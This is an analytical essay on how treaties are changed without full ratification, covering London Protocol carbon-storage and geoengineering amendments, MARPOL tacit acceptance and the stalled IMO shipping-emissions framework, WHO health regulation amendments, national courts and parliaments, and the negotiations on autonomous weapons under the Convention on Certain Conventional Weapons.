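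Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states can apply a treaty provisionally if the treaty provides for it or if the negotiating states "have in some other manner so agreed". Neither the Protocol nor the amendment mentioned provisional application, so the resolution had to serve as that agreement. It is unclear whether "negotiating states" includes those that joined a treaty after the negotiations. Bankes thinks this hardly matters when all the parties adopt the decision by consensus, as they seem to have done here.

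Another problem was that a party exporting carbon dioxide under the amendment would still be bound by the original ban in its relations with states that had not accepted the change. The resolution's fourth paragraph, quoted in IEAGHG's *The Adopted Provisional Application of the London Protocol's CCS Export Amendment* (2020), therefore affirms that exports under its terms "will not be in breach of article 6". In practice, the other parties allowed the willing ones to export.

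A government that wants to use the resolution has to take three steps:

1. It deposits a declaration with the IMO that it will apply the amendment provisionally.
2. It concludes an agreement or arrangement with the other country that confirms which of them issues the permits. If the importing country is not a party to the Protocol, the terms must also preserve the parties' duties to protect the sea.
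3. It notifies the IMO of the agreement or arrangement.

Dixon (2025), in *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025*, counted 12 declarations and ten bilateral agreements, many of them with Norway. Northern Lights, a carbon storage project under the Norwegian seabed, had begun operating. Dixon's organisation, the carbon storage research programme IEAGHG, says provisional application made the project possible. Governments have been less careful about the third step. In 2024 Denmark said it had agreements with five countries, but the secretariat had received only one.

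#### A way round ratification?

In 2019 only six of the Protocol's 53 parties had accepted the amendment, short of the two thirds required. The parties nonetheless adopted a resolution letting willing states apply the new text provisionally. This looks like a way around ratification, which is apparently why the parties wrote into the resolution that it sets no precedent under either treaty.

Bankes answers that each project requires an agreement between the countries involved, so one can conclude that every state the project affects will have consented. This is a good answer if the carbon dioxide stays where a company injects it, but a less complete one if a leak could reach a third country's waters. Bankes also warns that other amendments may not have this feature.

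According to the acceptance records, all 12 governments that had made declarations by November 2025 had also accepted the amendment. They did not wait for other states, but they still completed their own acceptance procedures. The other parties agreed by consensus that they could no longer block exports by doing nothing.

Provisional application could also remove the incentive to ratify, but acceptances became more frequent after the resolution. Six governments accepted the amendment in the ten years before the resolution, and ten did in the six years after it. Commercial interest in carbon storage grew over the same period, so the resolution may not have caused the increase.

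Unless the states have agreed otherwise, a government can end provisional application by giving notice that it does not intend to become a party. Ships and pipelines take decades to pay for themselves, so provisional application is an insecure basis for investing in them, and there is good reason to keep seeking the missing acceptances.

### An amendment on marine geoengineering

On 18 October 2013 the Protocol's parties adopted an amendment to turn the "should not" of 2008 into "shall not". Its new Article 6bis covers marine geoengineering, meaning deliberate intervention in the sea that manipulates natural processes, including to counteract climate change, and could cause serious harm. The article prohibits placing matter in the sea for techniques listed in a new Annex 4, unless the listing allows a government to issue a permit. The annex lists only ocean fertilisation and allows permits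 only for legitimate research.

This amendment also needs 37 acceptances. Dixon counted nine in November 2025: Australia, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. Until the amendment enters into force, the resolutions of 2008 and 2010 continue to apply, as the parties confirmed in the resolution adopting it (London Protocol, 2013).

The delay also prevents the parties from using the new annex. Once the amendment is in force, they should be able to add techniques to Annex 4 by a procedure like the one they used for carbon storage. In 2024 they discussed whether they could amend the annex before then. The Netherlands saw no problem. The United Kingdom thought this would cause confusion and might discourage further acceptances, and Finland did not want governments that had already accepted the amendment to have to revise their approvals. The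 parties did not make the change a priority.

Governments can still act through national law. Germany already regulates ocean fertilisation along the lines of the amendment and was preparing in 2024 to extend this approach to other techniques. Australia has accepted the amendment, but the changes to its law will take effect only when the amendment enters into force.

Provisional application would add less for geoengineering than it did for carbon dioxide exports. A government can restrict geoengineering before the amendment takes effect without breaking its obligations to the other parties, so it does not need their permission, as it does to export carbon dioxide early.

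Even if the amendment enters into force, it will cover only matter placed in the sea from ships, aircraft, platforms and other structures at sea. A company in Halifax, Canada, has been adding alkaline material to the harbour through a pipe on land, and Canada's law on disposal at sea does not cover this. More ratifications or a longer annex would not bring the pipe under Article 6bis.

### What the comparison isolates

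| Change | Route | Adopted | What it needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon storage under the seabed | Annex | 2006 | 100 days; parties could opt out | In force in February 2007 for all parties |
| Ocean fertilisation | Interpretive resolution | 2008 | Nothing further | Applies under both treaties; legal force disputed |
| Export of carbon dioxide | Amendment of an article | 2009 | Two thirds of parties, now 37 | 16 acceptances; not in force |
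| Marine geoengineering | New article and annexes | 2013 | Two thirds of parties, now 37 | 9 acceptances; not in force |
| Export of carbon dioxide, in the meantime | Provisional application | 2019 | A declaration by each willing party | 12 declarations and ten bilateral agreements |

The carbon storage changes of 2006 and 2009 are the best pair to compare because they concern the same technology, under the same treaty, only three years apart. Most of the 39 parties that have not accepted the export amendment probably do not strongly object to it, since they let others apply it, and many may have no plans to ship carbon dioxide. Their silence would have counted as consent under the annex procedure, but under the amendment procedure it has kept the amendment out of force for more than 16 years.

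Even these two changes differ in more than their legal route. The 2006 change removed a ban that governments regarded as a mistake, and it let each country with suitable rock act alone. Exports matter to fewer countries and require a partner country. Companies also adopted carbon storage more slowly than governments had expected, so for years governments had little reason to hurry because there was not much carbon dioxide to export.

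The two pending amendments made similarly slow progress despite having different supporters. Twelve years after adoption, the export amendment had seven acceptances and the geoengineering amendment had nine. The export amendment permits a business that several governments want to promote, while the geoengineering amendment restricts an activity that few companies were pursuing in 2013. This suggests that the need for each government to act delayed both, and it gives only limited support to the most obvious rival explanation, commercial interest.

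The comparison is weaker evidence about adoption. Governments did not choose these routes at random, and they may have adopted the amendments more readily because any government could stay out by doing nothing. The comparison also cannot show that an annex would have suited geoengineering from the start. The parties needed a new article because the Protocol had no clear prohibition that an annex could extend.

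## Binding states that have not ratified the change

The London Protocol's annex procedure is fast because it treats silence as consent. Lawyers disagree about how much such consent can justify, and the disagreement came up at the IMO in 2025, when governments were about to vote on a global charge for ships' greenhouse gas emissions.

### The dispute over consent

Andrew Guzman argued in *Against Consent* (2012) that international law gives too much weight to consent. If every state must agree to a rule, states can adopt only rules that leave none of them worse off. Suppose a rule would benefit 99 states by 10 each and harm the hundredth by 5. The others would gain 990 in total, but the hundredth can block the rule. They could pay it to agree, as the Montreal Protocol's fund pays developing countries. But a state that knows its agreement is worth 990 has little reason to settle for 5, and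 other states may then raise objections to get paid too.

On this view, a state that ratifies a treaty with a tacit or majority amendment procedure has already consented to amendments properly made under it, and in return the procedure binds the other parties too. The history of ship safety rules supports this argument. Governments had to accept amendments to the 1960 safety convention expressly, and none of the amendments they adopted between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances to enter into force. The 1974 convention that replaced it introduced tacit acceptance.

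One objection to advance consent is that a national parliament that approved a pollution treaty decades ago could not debate a charge that nobody had yet proposed. Laurence Helfer's *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (2008) examines how states acquire obligations that they did not individually accept. Curtis Bradley, in a 2003 article on international delegations and the US Constitution, worried that such procedures bypass the Senate and Congress. He proposed that American courts presume that an international body's decisions have no direct effect in US law until Congress acts.

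Tacit acceptance is also harder on states with few diplomats. A government that cannot send anyone to a meeting cannot vote on adopting the change, and if nobody at home reads the notice that follows, its silence counts as acceptance.

Jutta Brunnée, in *COPing with Consent* (2002), looks beyond formal consent to whether states had a real part in making a rule. This helps explain why states can accept a procedure for decades and then find it unacceptable for one proposal. Any parliament that approved a treaty on ship pollution could have predicted new rules on fuel sampling, so its advance consent easily covers them. Its consent to a new international charge is much weaker, even if the same words in the treaty authorise both.

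### How silence works under MARPOL

The International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, known as MARPOL, dates from 1973. Its annexes contain the detailed rules, with air pollution in Annex VI. South Africa's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act* (1986) reproduces Article 16, which sets out the usual steps for changing an annex:

1. A party proposes an amendment, and the IMO circulates it at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
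2. The parties adopt it by two thirds of those present and voting.
3. The IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee sets a date, at least ten months away, on which the amendment will count as accepted.
4. The amendment fails if, before that date, a third of the parties object, or parties whose fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
5. Otherwise it enters into force six months later for every party except those that have declared that they do not accept it, or that it needs their express approval.

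An objection can therefore help block the amendment for everyone, while a declaration can exempt only the party that makes it. The committee can also require explicit acceptance when it adopts an amendment. The table applies both procedures to Annex VI, which has 108 parties according to the IMO.

| | Tacit acceptance | Explicit acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of silence | Counts as acceptance | Counts for nothing |
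| Condition for success | Fewer than 36 parties object, with less than half of world tonnage | At least 72 parties accept, with at least half of world tonnage |
| Who is bound | Every party that has not opted out | Only parties that have accepted |
| Earliest entry into force | 16 months after adoption | Six months after reaching the threshold, with no deadline |

Abstentions do not count in the adoption vote. If only 60 of the 108 parties vote yes or no, 40 votes are enough to adopt an amendment, which will then bind the 48 that took no position unless they opt out. But the tonnage rule gives great weight to a few governments. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register well over two fifths of the world's merchant fleet, so they could come close to blocking an amendment on their own.

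Most amendments enter into force without difficulty. In 2016 the committee adopted a requirement for ships to report their fuel consumption. An IMO resolution set 1 September 2017 as the date of acceptance, so the rule took effect in March 2018. The University of Oregon's *Amendments To the Appendix to Annex V* records another change that entered into force in August 2005 after no party had objected.

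Opting out of an amendment gives a government less freedom than it may appear to. Under Article 16 of MARPOL, a party that declines an amendment is treated as a non-party for that amendment. Article 5 requires parties to treat the ships of non-parties no more favourably than other ships. A ship whose home country has opted out could therefore still face the new rules in other countries' ports. For rich and developing countries alike, the adoption vote therefore usually matters more than the later choice to opt out.

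### The charge on shipping emissions

In April 2025 the committee approved the Net-Zero Framework, a set of draft amendments to Annex VI, by 63 votes to 16. The framework would require ships above 5,000 gross tonnage to reduce the greenhouse gases they emit per unit of energy they use. A ship that missed its target would have to use surplus units from cleaner ships or buy "remedial units" by paying into a new fund. The fund would reward ships that used very clean fuels and help developing countries with the transition.

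Approval only allowed the IMO to circulate the text, and formal adoption was due at a special session in October. BIMCO, an international association of shipowners, calls the support in April "less than impressive" in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), because many governments with strong views had abstained. The United States did not attend.

#### Does a payment belong in MARPOL?

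Several governments argued that an economic measure went beyond the convention's scope. Their argument rested on Article 16(7), which requires an annex amendment to relate to the substance of the annex and be consistent with the convention's articles.

Sheeran (2024), in *The Legality of Revenue Disbursement from an Economic Measure*, argues that emissions pricing can meet both conditions because its main purpose is to cut pollution from ships and the revenue is secondary. Sheeran adds that some of the money could go to purposes outside shipping, because the convention's parties also have duties to protect the sea and help vulnerable countries. Sheeran works for Opportunity Green, which campaigns for climate action in shipping, and wrote the paper before governments had agreed the framework's text.

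The argument is strong for the charge itself, because a price that makes ships burn cleaner fuel clearly relates to air pollution from ships. The argument is weaker when the revenue is spent on things less connected to ships, because almost any public spending could then qualify if a charge on fuel funded it. Pricing shipping emissions could raise 40 to 60 billion dollars a year, according to a World Bank estimate that Sheeran cites, but the framework would probably raise less because it would charge only for emissions above its limits.

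According to BIMCO, the IMO's legal division advised that the parties could use MARPOL for this purpose if they decided to. Despite this advice, several delegations were still arguing in November 2026 that any mandatory contribution fell outside Annex VI, Ship & Bunker reported in *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

#### A late proposal to change the procedure

At the October session, the United States asked the committee to use explicit acceptance. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reports that the US and Saudi Arabia thought explicit acceptance, the slower procedure, was appropriate for such a divisive measure. Most of the governments that spoke wanted to keep tacit acceptance. They replied that they had designed the framework around it and that nobody had questioned this before. According to the IMO's website,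 most amendments needing explicit acceptance never entered into force.

The proposal had some merit, because Article 16 offers explicit acceptance as an ordinary option and parliaments might reasonably expect a vote on a new charge. But any government worried about its parliament could already have declared that the amendment would not bind it without its express approval. That would have protected its domestic procedure without delaying other states. It would not have exempted its ships from the charge in foreign ports, however, and the American complaint was largely about costs to trade.

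The draft's timetable made the proposal more damaging. Ships had to begin monitoring on 1 January 2028, a date based on tacit acceptance. Under explicit acceptance, the amendment might have entered into force after some of its own deadlines, and BIMCO could not rule out that the requirements already due would apply retroactively.

Article 16 does not specify the majority needed to choose explicit acceptance. IMO committees normally decide by a simple majority of the member states present and voting, so a bare majority could apparently have imposed the slower procedure on an amendment that two thirds supported. Supporters of a contested amendment would benefit from settling the acceptance procedure before they negotiate the amendment's dates.

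The committee never voted on the proposal. According to the *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) from LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, a drafting group put both options in the text. The meeting ended before the full committee could consider them.

#### The vote to adjourn

On the last day, 17 October, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49 (DNV, *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*). The law firm King & Spalding counts another 29 states that abstained or were absent.

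Adjournment needed only a simple majority of IMO members, including those outside Annex VI, whereas adoption needed two thirds of the Annex VI parties voting. The opponents would probably have won under the adoption rule too. If the same 106 states had voted on adoption, the framework would have needed 71 votes. Only 49 states voted to continue the meeting, so supporters would have had to win over 22 of the states that voted to adjourn. That is a wide gap, although some of those states may have wanted more time without opposing the framework, and some may not have been entitled to vote on adoption.

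The procedure also did not explain why the position had changed since April. In August the US Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*, published by four members of the US cabinet, called for defeating the framework. The United States later threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the fee, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). Tristan Smith, a shipping researcher at University College London, told the Baltic Exchange that American threats, including tariffs, had changed governments' positions.

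The votes fit that account. Global Government Forum's *Landmark deal to cut global shipping emissions hits major hurdle* reports that China and the Bahamas, which had supported the framework in April, voted for delay, and that Greece, Cyprus, and Antigua and Barbuda moved from support to abstention. Governments also had doubts about costs and fuel supplies, so nobody can say how many votes the threats changed. But they had known about the costs and the two-thirds rule in April, and the American campaign was the most obvious new factor.

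The law of treaties offers little protection against such pressure. The Vienna Convention invalidates a state's consent to a treaty if someone obtained it by threatening the state's representative personally, or by the unlawful threat or use of force against the state. Neither rule covers a vote to postpone a treaty change. The conference that adopted the Convention condemned economic coercion in a separate declaration, but governments did not make such coercion a ground for invalidity.

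#### A second deferral

The adjournment also delayed several unrelated amendments to Annex VI, including stricter air pollution limits in the North-East Atlantic. Britain and Norway asked the IMO to circulate these again, according to the Council of the EU's *Non-paper from the Commission drafted to facilitate EU co-ordination* (2026). The committee adopted them in spring 2026, as the ship inspection company Bureau Veritas reports. The parties to Annex VI could still adopt new rules within months, provided that the rules did not include the charge.

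The committee planned to resume the special session on 4 December, subject to confirmation, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026). In *U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax* (Pigott, 2026), the US State Department took credit for forcing the IMO to consider alternatives without a carbon charge.

When the committee met on 30 November, it extended its regular meeting to fill the day reserved for the special session. The week ended on 4 December without a vote. The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, explained that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate carrying out the rules later (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). His concern is reasonable because MARPOL relies on governments to inspect ships. But most parties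 still backed the framework, including the EU, China, Brazil and small island states, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026).

Governments instead approved an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. The outline would start with one level of emissions targets rather than the framework's two, and would let companies invest in emissions projects instead of paying into the fund. The rules would enter into force in 2029, about two years later than governments had planned. Tuvalu's transport minister said the country might take the matter to the International Court of Justice.

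Because the parties never adopted the framework, the period for objections never began. The case therefore provides no evidence about whether tacit acceptance would have worked for a carbon charge. It does show that tacit acceptance cannot supply the majority needed to adopt a measure.

### A rejection that bound only one state

The International Health Regulations require their 196 parties to detect and report dangerous outbreaks. Under Article 22 of the constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO), such regulations bind every member that does not reject them or make a reservation in time. Unlike under MARPOL, states that reject a change cannot block it for the others, however many reject it.

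The WHO's assembly adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations by consensus on 1 June 2024. The amendments created a new alert level called a "pandemic emergency", required each country to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations, and set up a committee and a financing arrangement to help countries comply. The WHO notified governments on 19 September 2024, and they had ten months to reject the amendments. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, less than 16 months after adoption.

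The United States rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. It had already given notice that it was leaving the WHO, but believed the amendments would still bind it. It objected to vague language, too little public involvement and a threat to national sovereignty. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that the amendments would let the WHO order lockdowns. That claim was wrong, because the regulations define the WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice. The complaint about public involvement had more substance, because governments settled the final wording only at the end of the World Health Assembly that adopted the amendments, although the original proposals had circulated since 2022.

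The rejection left the other parties free to go ahead. It also gave a new American government a chance to review a decision its predecessor had supported. An objection period can provide some democratic control even when no parliament votes, but only if the government is paying attention and willing to use it.

An individual right to reject might not have saved the shipping framework. The American government may have used a different tactic against the health amendments simply because it took office after they had passed, when rejection was the only option left. Opting out would also achieve less in shipping. A country that rejects the health amendments avoids new duties at home, but if it opted out of the shipping framework, its shipowners could still face foreign inspectors enforcing MARPOL.

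Earlier opt-outs can also complicate later changes. In 2022 governments shortened the time for rejecting amendments from 18 months to ten. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected that change, so they kept the 18-month deadline, which gave them until March 2026 to decide on the 2024 amendments.

### When national courts do not recognise the change

International law can bind a state to a change that its own courts will not enforce. The US federal appeals court in Washington dealt with this problem in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a case about the pesticide methyl bromide. The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to stop producing it by 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical.

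The parties decided how much methyl bromide the United States could use for critical purposes that year. They also limited new production, because American companies already held stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA. It argued that the agency's rule allowed more new production than the parties' decisions permitted, and that those decisions were binding law.

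The court disagreed. It treated the protocol's clause on critical uses as an agreement to agree later, and the decisions as political commitments that governments could enforce through negotiation. If the decisions were law that American courts had to apply, Congress would either have given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's consent. The court thought either would raise serious constitutional problems, so it read the legislation to avoid them.

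The protocol's adjustments, which the ruling did not concern, have a firmer basis in American law. Congress defined the Montreal Protocol in the Clean Air Act to include adjustments, and instructed the EPA to speed up its phase-out when the parties agree on a faster schedule. Congress could do this because it knew which chemicals and what kind of limits were involved. The ruling still leaves some doubt about how far such advance approval can go.

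Germany's Constitutional Court faced a related question about NATO. In April 1999 the alliance's members approved a new strategic concept that included crisis operations beyond the defence of their own territory. The German government did not seek approval from the Bundestag, the country's parliament. The parliamentary group of the left-wing PDS argued that the concept changed the 1949 treaty and so needed parliament's consent.

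In November 2001 the court ruled for the government. It found that the members had not meant to amend the treaty and that the concept developed the alliance within its existing framework. Parliament's approval of a treaty covers a programme that the government can develop with other states, but the government violates parliament's rights if it goes beyond that programme. The government also cannot turn the alliance away from its purpose of keeping peace, which is the constitutional basis for German membership.

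The German court could be flexible partly because parliament had another safeguard. Under the court's earlier case law, the Bundestag must approve each armed deployment abroad, so a broad new reading of the alliance's purpose could not by itself authorize one. Treaty drafters can use a similar arrangement, in which the parties develop general rules without ratification but each burdensome application requires national approval.

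Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a state cannot use either judgment to excuse a breach to the other parties. A government that loses in its own courts can therefore still be in breach under international law.

### How parliaments deal with silence

In Britain, the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the government to place most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying them. The House of Commons can repeatedly delay ratification by voting against it. But the act defines ratification as a formal step, such as depositing an instrument. When an amendment binds Britain because the government does not object, the government takes no such step, so the 21-day procedure does not apply.

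British courts do not apply a treaty change unless legislation gives it effect. Parliament has made this easier for shipping. Since 2015 the Merchant Shipping Act has allowed ministers to write regulations that refer to an international text as it changes, so a new MARPOL rule can become British law without another vote. This is sensible for technical standards, because British rules could otherwise differ from those in foreign ports. An emissions charge would probably need clearer authority, because British ministers cannot raise money without Parliament's approval.

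The Dutch constitution requires parliamentary approval for treaties, but a 1994 law exempts changes to annexes that only carry out the treaty. When parliament approves the original treaty, it can reserve the right to approve such changes later. A government whose parliament has reserved this right could declare under MARPOL that an amendment needs its express approval, so that its silence would not bind it while parliament deliberates.

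Publication also matters, because a parliament can hardly supervise its government's silence on a treaty change unless the text is published. The Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad, printed MARPOL's environmental rules for polar shipping in 2015, before they counted as accepted on 1 July 2016, so members of parliament could still question the government in time. The earlier Montreal adjustment on HCFCs had appeared there only after it became binding.

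### Checks before choosing a route without ratification

A drafter can run the following checks before proposing a change that will bind states by silence or by majority:

1. **Scope.** Find the clause that limits what the procedure can change, and write down how each part of the proposal fits it. If a charge, a new institution or a new criminal offence fits only with difficulty, consider moving it to an agreement that states will ratify.
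2. **Votes.** Count separately the votes needed to adopt the change, to block it afterwards and to adjourn the meeting. The states entitled to vote may differ each time.
3. **Procedure and dates.** If the meeting can switch to explicit acceptance, get agreement on the procedure early. Set deadlines as a number of months after entry into force, so that a delay does not make them impossible to meet.
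4. **Opting out.** Work out what a state gains by staying outside. If it gains little because others will enforce the change against its companies, expect it to fight adoption and to put pressure on other governments.
5. **National law.** Ask the governments that matter most whether their courts and agencies can apply the change without new legislation. For those that cannot, compare the time they need with the objection period. The Basel Convention's six months were too short for Turkey to finish its procedures on plastic waste.
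6. **Notice.** Send a plain summary of the new duties and the objection deadline to the responsible ministry as well as the embassy, and ask governments to publish both. For states with few officials, offer a briefing before the deadline.
7. **Bundling.** Keep routine changes out of a contested package. Supporters sometimes hope that popular measures will carry a difficult one, but an adjournment can delay them all.

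## Autonomous weapons and other AI questions under existing treaties

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Since 2013, governments have discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that its parties can extend by adding protocols. A new protocol would need few ratifications, but the parties decide by consensus, and in November 2026 they agreed only to continue drafting. With two Council of Europe treaties, on AI and on data protection, the difficulty came after adoption, when governments were slow to ratify them.

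### How the convention takes on new weapons

The weapons convention has 128 parties. Its main articles are mostly procedural, and the restrictions are in five protocols, each on a class of weapon: fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A state must accept at least two protocols when it joins and can decline the others. Article 8 lets the parties add protocols on weapons that the existing ones do not cover. A new protocol enters into force six months after 20 states accept it and binds only the states that accept it.

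Adoption is the harder step. Parties must adopt a new protocol the same way negotiators adopted the original ones in 1980, by consensus. In practice, they now need consensus for everything, including a meeting's agenda. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus "has gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement". Magnus Løvold, who covers the talks closely in his newsletter, favours a treaty.

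This is the soft veto described in Bélanger and Morin's survey. It lets a government stop the others from making rules for themselves in this forum. It doesn't protect anyone from unwanted obligations, since no party has to accept a protocol.

### Blinding lasers and cluster munitions

States have used the convention to ban a new weapon before. In October 1995 its first review conference adopted a protocol against laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, before any army was known to have used them widely. The protocol entered into force in July 1998, and its parties include the United States, Russia and China. It had 111 parties in May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report.

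Governments could accept this ban partly because it was narrow. Armies kept their lasers for measuring distances and guiding weapons, and the protocol does not cover blindness that these lasers cause incidentally. Few governments had invested heavily in blinding weapons, so most gave up little. The United States had resisted a ban for years and changed its position only weeks before the conference.

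Cluster munitions, which scatter smaller bombs over a wide area, were already in many arsenals when governments tried to restrict them. In 2006 the convention's parties could not agree to negotiate a ban. Norway and other governments started talks outside the convention and in May 2008 adopted a separate treaty banning the weapons. More than 100 states have joined it, but the United States, Russia and China have not.

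Talks under the older convention continued anyway. In November 2011 its fourth review conference considered a draft protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed newer ones under certain conditions. The United States, Russia and China supported it. About 50 states, many of them parties to the 2008 ban, opposed it because they thought a weaker treaty would make the remaining weapons look lawful, and it failed. The draft's supporters could fairly say that it would have restricted the countries with the largest stockpiles, which the 2008 ban did not bind.

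The veto can therefore also serve governments that want stronger rules. Autonomous weapons resemble cluster munitions more than blinding lasers in one important way, because armies already value autonomy and can add it to many kinds of weapon. The chance to act before anyone uses them is also passing. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) cites reports of civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

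### From informal talks to a set of elements

In November 2013 the parties agreed to hold four days of informal expert talks the following May. The fifth review conference turned these talks into a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. The group agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019, but governments still wanted very different results. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists proposals ranging from a binding instrument to no further legal measures. At the sixth review conference, in 2021, many governments asked for a mandate to negotiate a treaty but did not get one.

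In 2023, the parties gave the group the more specific task of formulating by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). This let governments discuss the content of the rules before deciding whether they would be binding. In September 2025, 42 countries declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. By August 2026, more than 70 states shared that view, 66 of them parties to the convention, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026).

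The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and attack a target without operator intervention. They exclude systems where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. Under the elements, states should keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target and the area and duration of an operation, and be able to deactivate the weapons where feasible. States should also guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too much. Responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine.

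These are useful points of agreement, but much of the wording restates duties that armies already have. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, noted that the experts had not agreed on any specific prohibitions. It wants a protocol to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot predict. 日本時事新聞 reports that the second ban had wide support but does not appear in the final text.

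### Does existing law already cover these weapons?

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, apply whatever weapon an army uses. An attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians, and take precautions. The first guiding principle confirms that these rules apply fully to autonomous weapons. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) adds that what the law requires often depends on how an army uses a weapon, and recommends clarifying the rules by studying how armies have used autonomous functions.

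The United States argued in a paper of 4 November 2026 that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions, used properly, could reduce the danger to civilians. It preferred a nonbinding text because governments could apply it at once and revise it as technology changed. An American official had told Breaking Defense (2023) that treaty talks would probably fail while governments disagreed so deeply about their purpose, and that governments should first clarify how existing law restricts these weapons.

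Supporters of a protocol can accept that existing law applies and still find it too general. A commander must distinguish soldiers from civilians, but no existing treaty sets out how predictable an autonomous weapon must be, or how long it may search for targets before a person checks on it. Two armies could answer these questions differently and both claim to comply. A specific rule can also make it unnecessary to settle a dispute about a general one. Before 1995 governments disagreed about whether deliberate blinding violated the existing ban on unnecessary suffering, and the laser protocol let them agree on a rule without resolving that point.

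Existing law also binds states unevenly. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) points out that Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions legally requires many states to review new weapons. The United States has not ratified that protocol, though it reviews weapons as a matter of policy.

Reinterpretation would not easily fill the gap. Even if the 128 parties to the weapons convention agreed on how to read the Geneva Conventions, they would be only some of the parties to those treaties, which almost every state has joined. Their agreement would be good evidence of what the law means, but in the whaling case the International Court of Justice required the agreement of all parties to the treaty.

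The American argument for flexibility is reasonable for technical guidance, which may need frequent revision. It is weaker for a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can predict, because if better technology made a weapon's effects predictable, the weapon would fall outside the ban without any change to the text. Governments could put the ban in a protocol and the technical guidance in a nonbinding document.

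### Competing mandates for the 2026 conference

The experts' mandate was ending, so the seventh review conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, had to decide what came next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol in one year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed two years. The United States wanted five years of work on a nonbinding text.

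| | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft by the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Peru's ambassador | New protocol | Draft by the 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| United States | Nonbinding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument whose legal nature is undecided | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

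#### The dispute over observers

Russia's first objection was about when and how observers could speak, rather than about weapons. The European Union attends as an observer and had often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner", and their session to stop if any party complained. Ireland called this a prospective veto over what observers could say. The United States also disagreed with Russia's conditions.

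The same dispute had prevented two smaller meetings under the convention from adopting agendas the week before. On 16 November, Russia blocked the review conference's agenda too (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, though delegates still discussed the mandate. In many other forums, a majority vote could have settled the matter.

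#### How the wording changed

Early in the week, most governments that took a position supported Schialer's proposal. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text then changed in closed meetings. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main provisions in square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute. On Friday, the term "framework protocol" appeared in the text. The treaty was already a framework, and nobody seemed sure what the new term meant. Later versions called for a protocol, then for an instrument, presumably also a protocol, and then for an instrument with binding and nonbinding elements.

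At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still called on the experts to "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

Russia's delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, the majority's concessions on the type of instrument could not have won Russia's agreement. Supporters of a mandate would benefit from finding out early which words an opponent's government has ruled out, and from deciding beforehand when no decision would be better than a weak one.

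#### What the parties adopted

The experts must now write, by consensus, an instrument that explains which principles of humanitarian law apply to these weapons and how to carry them out. They will also consider whether the law needs further development. Their report must recommend what legal form the text should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group meets on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and the parties meet on 10–12 November that year.

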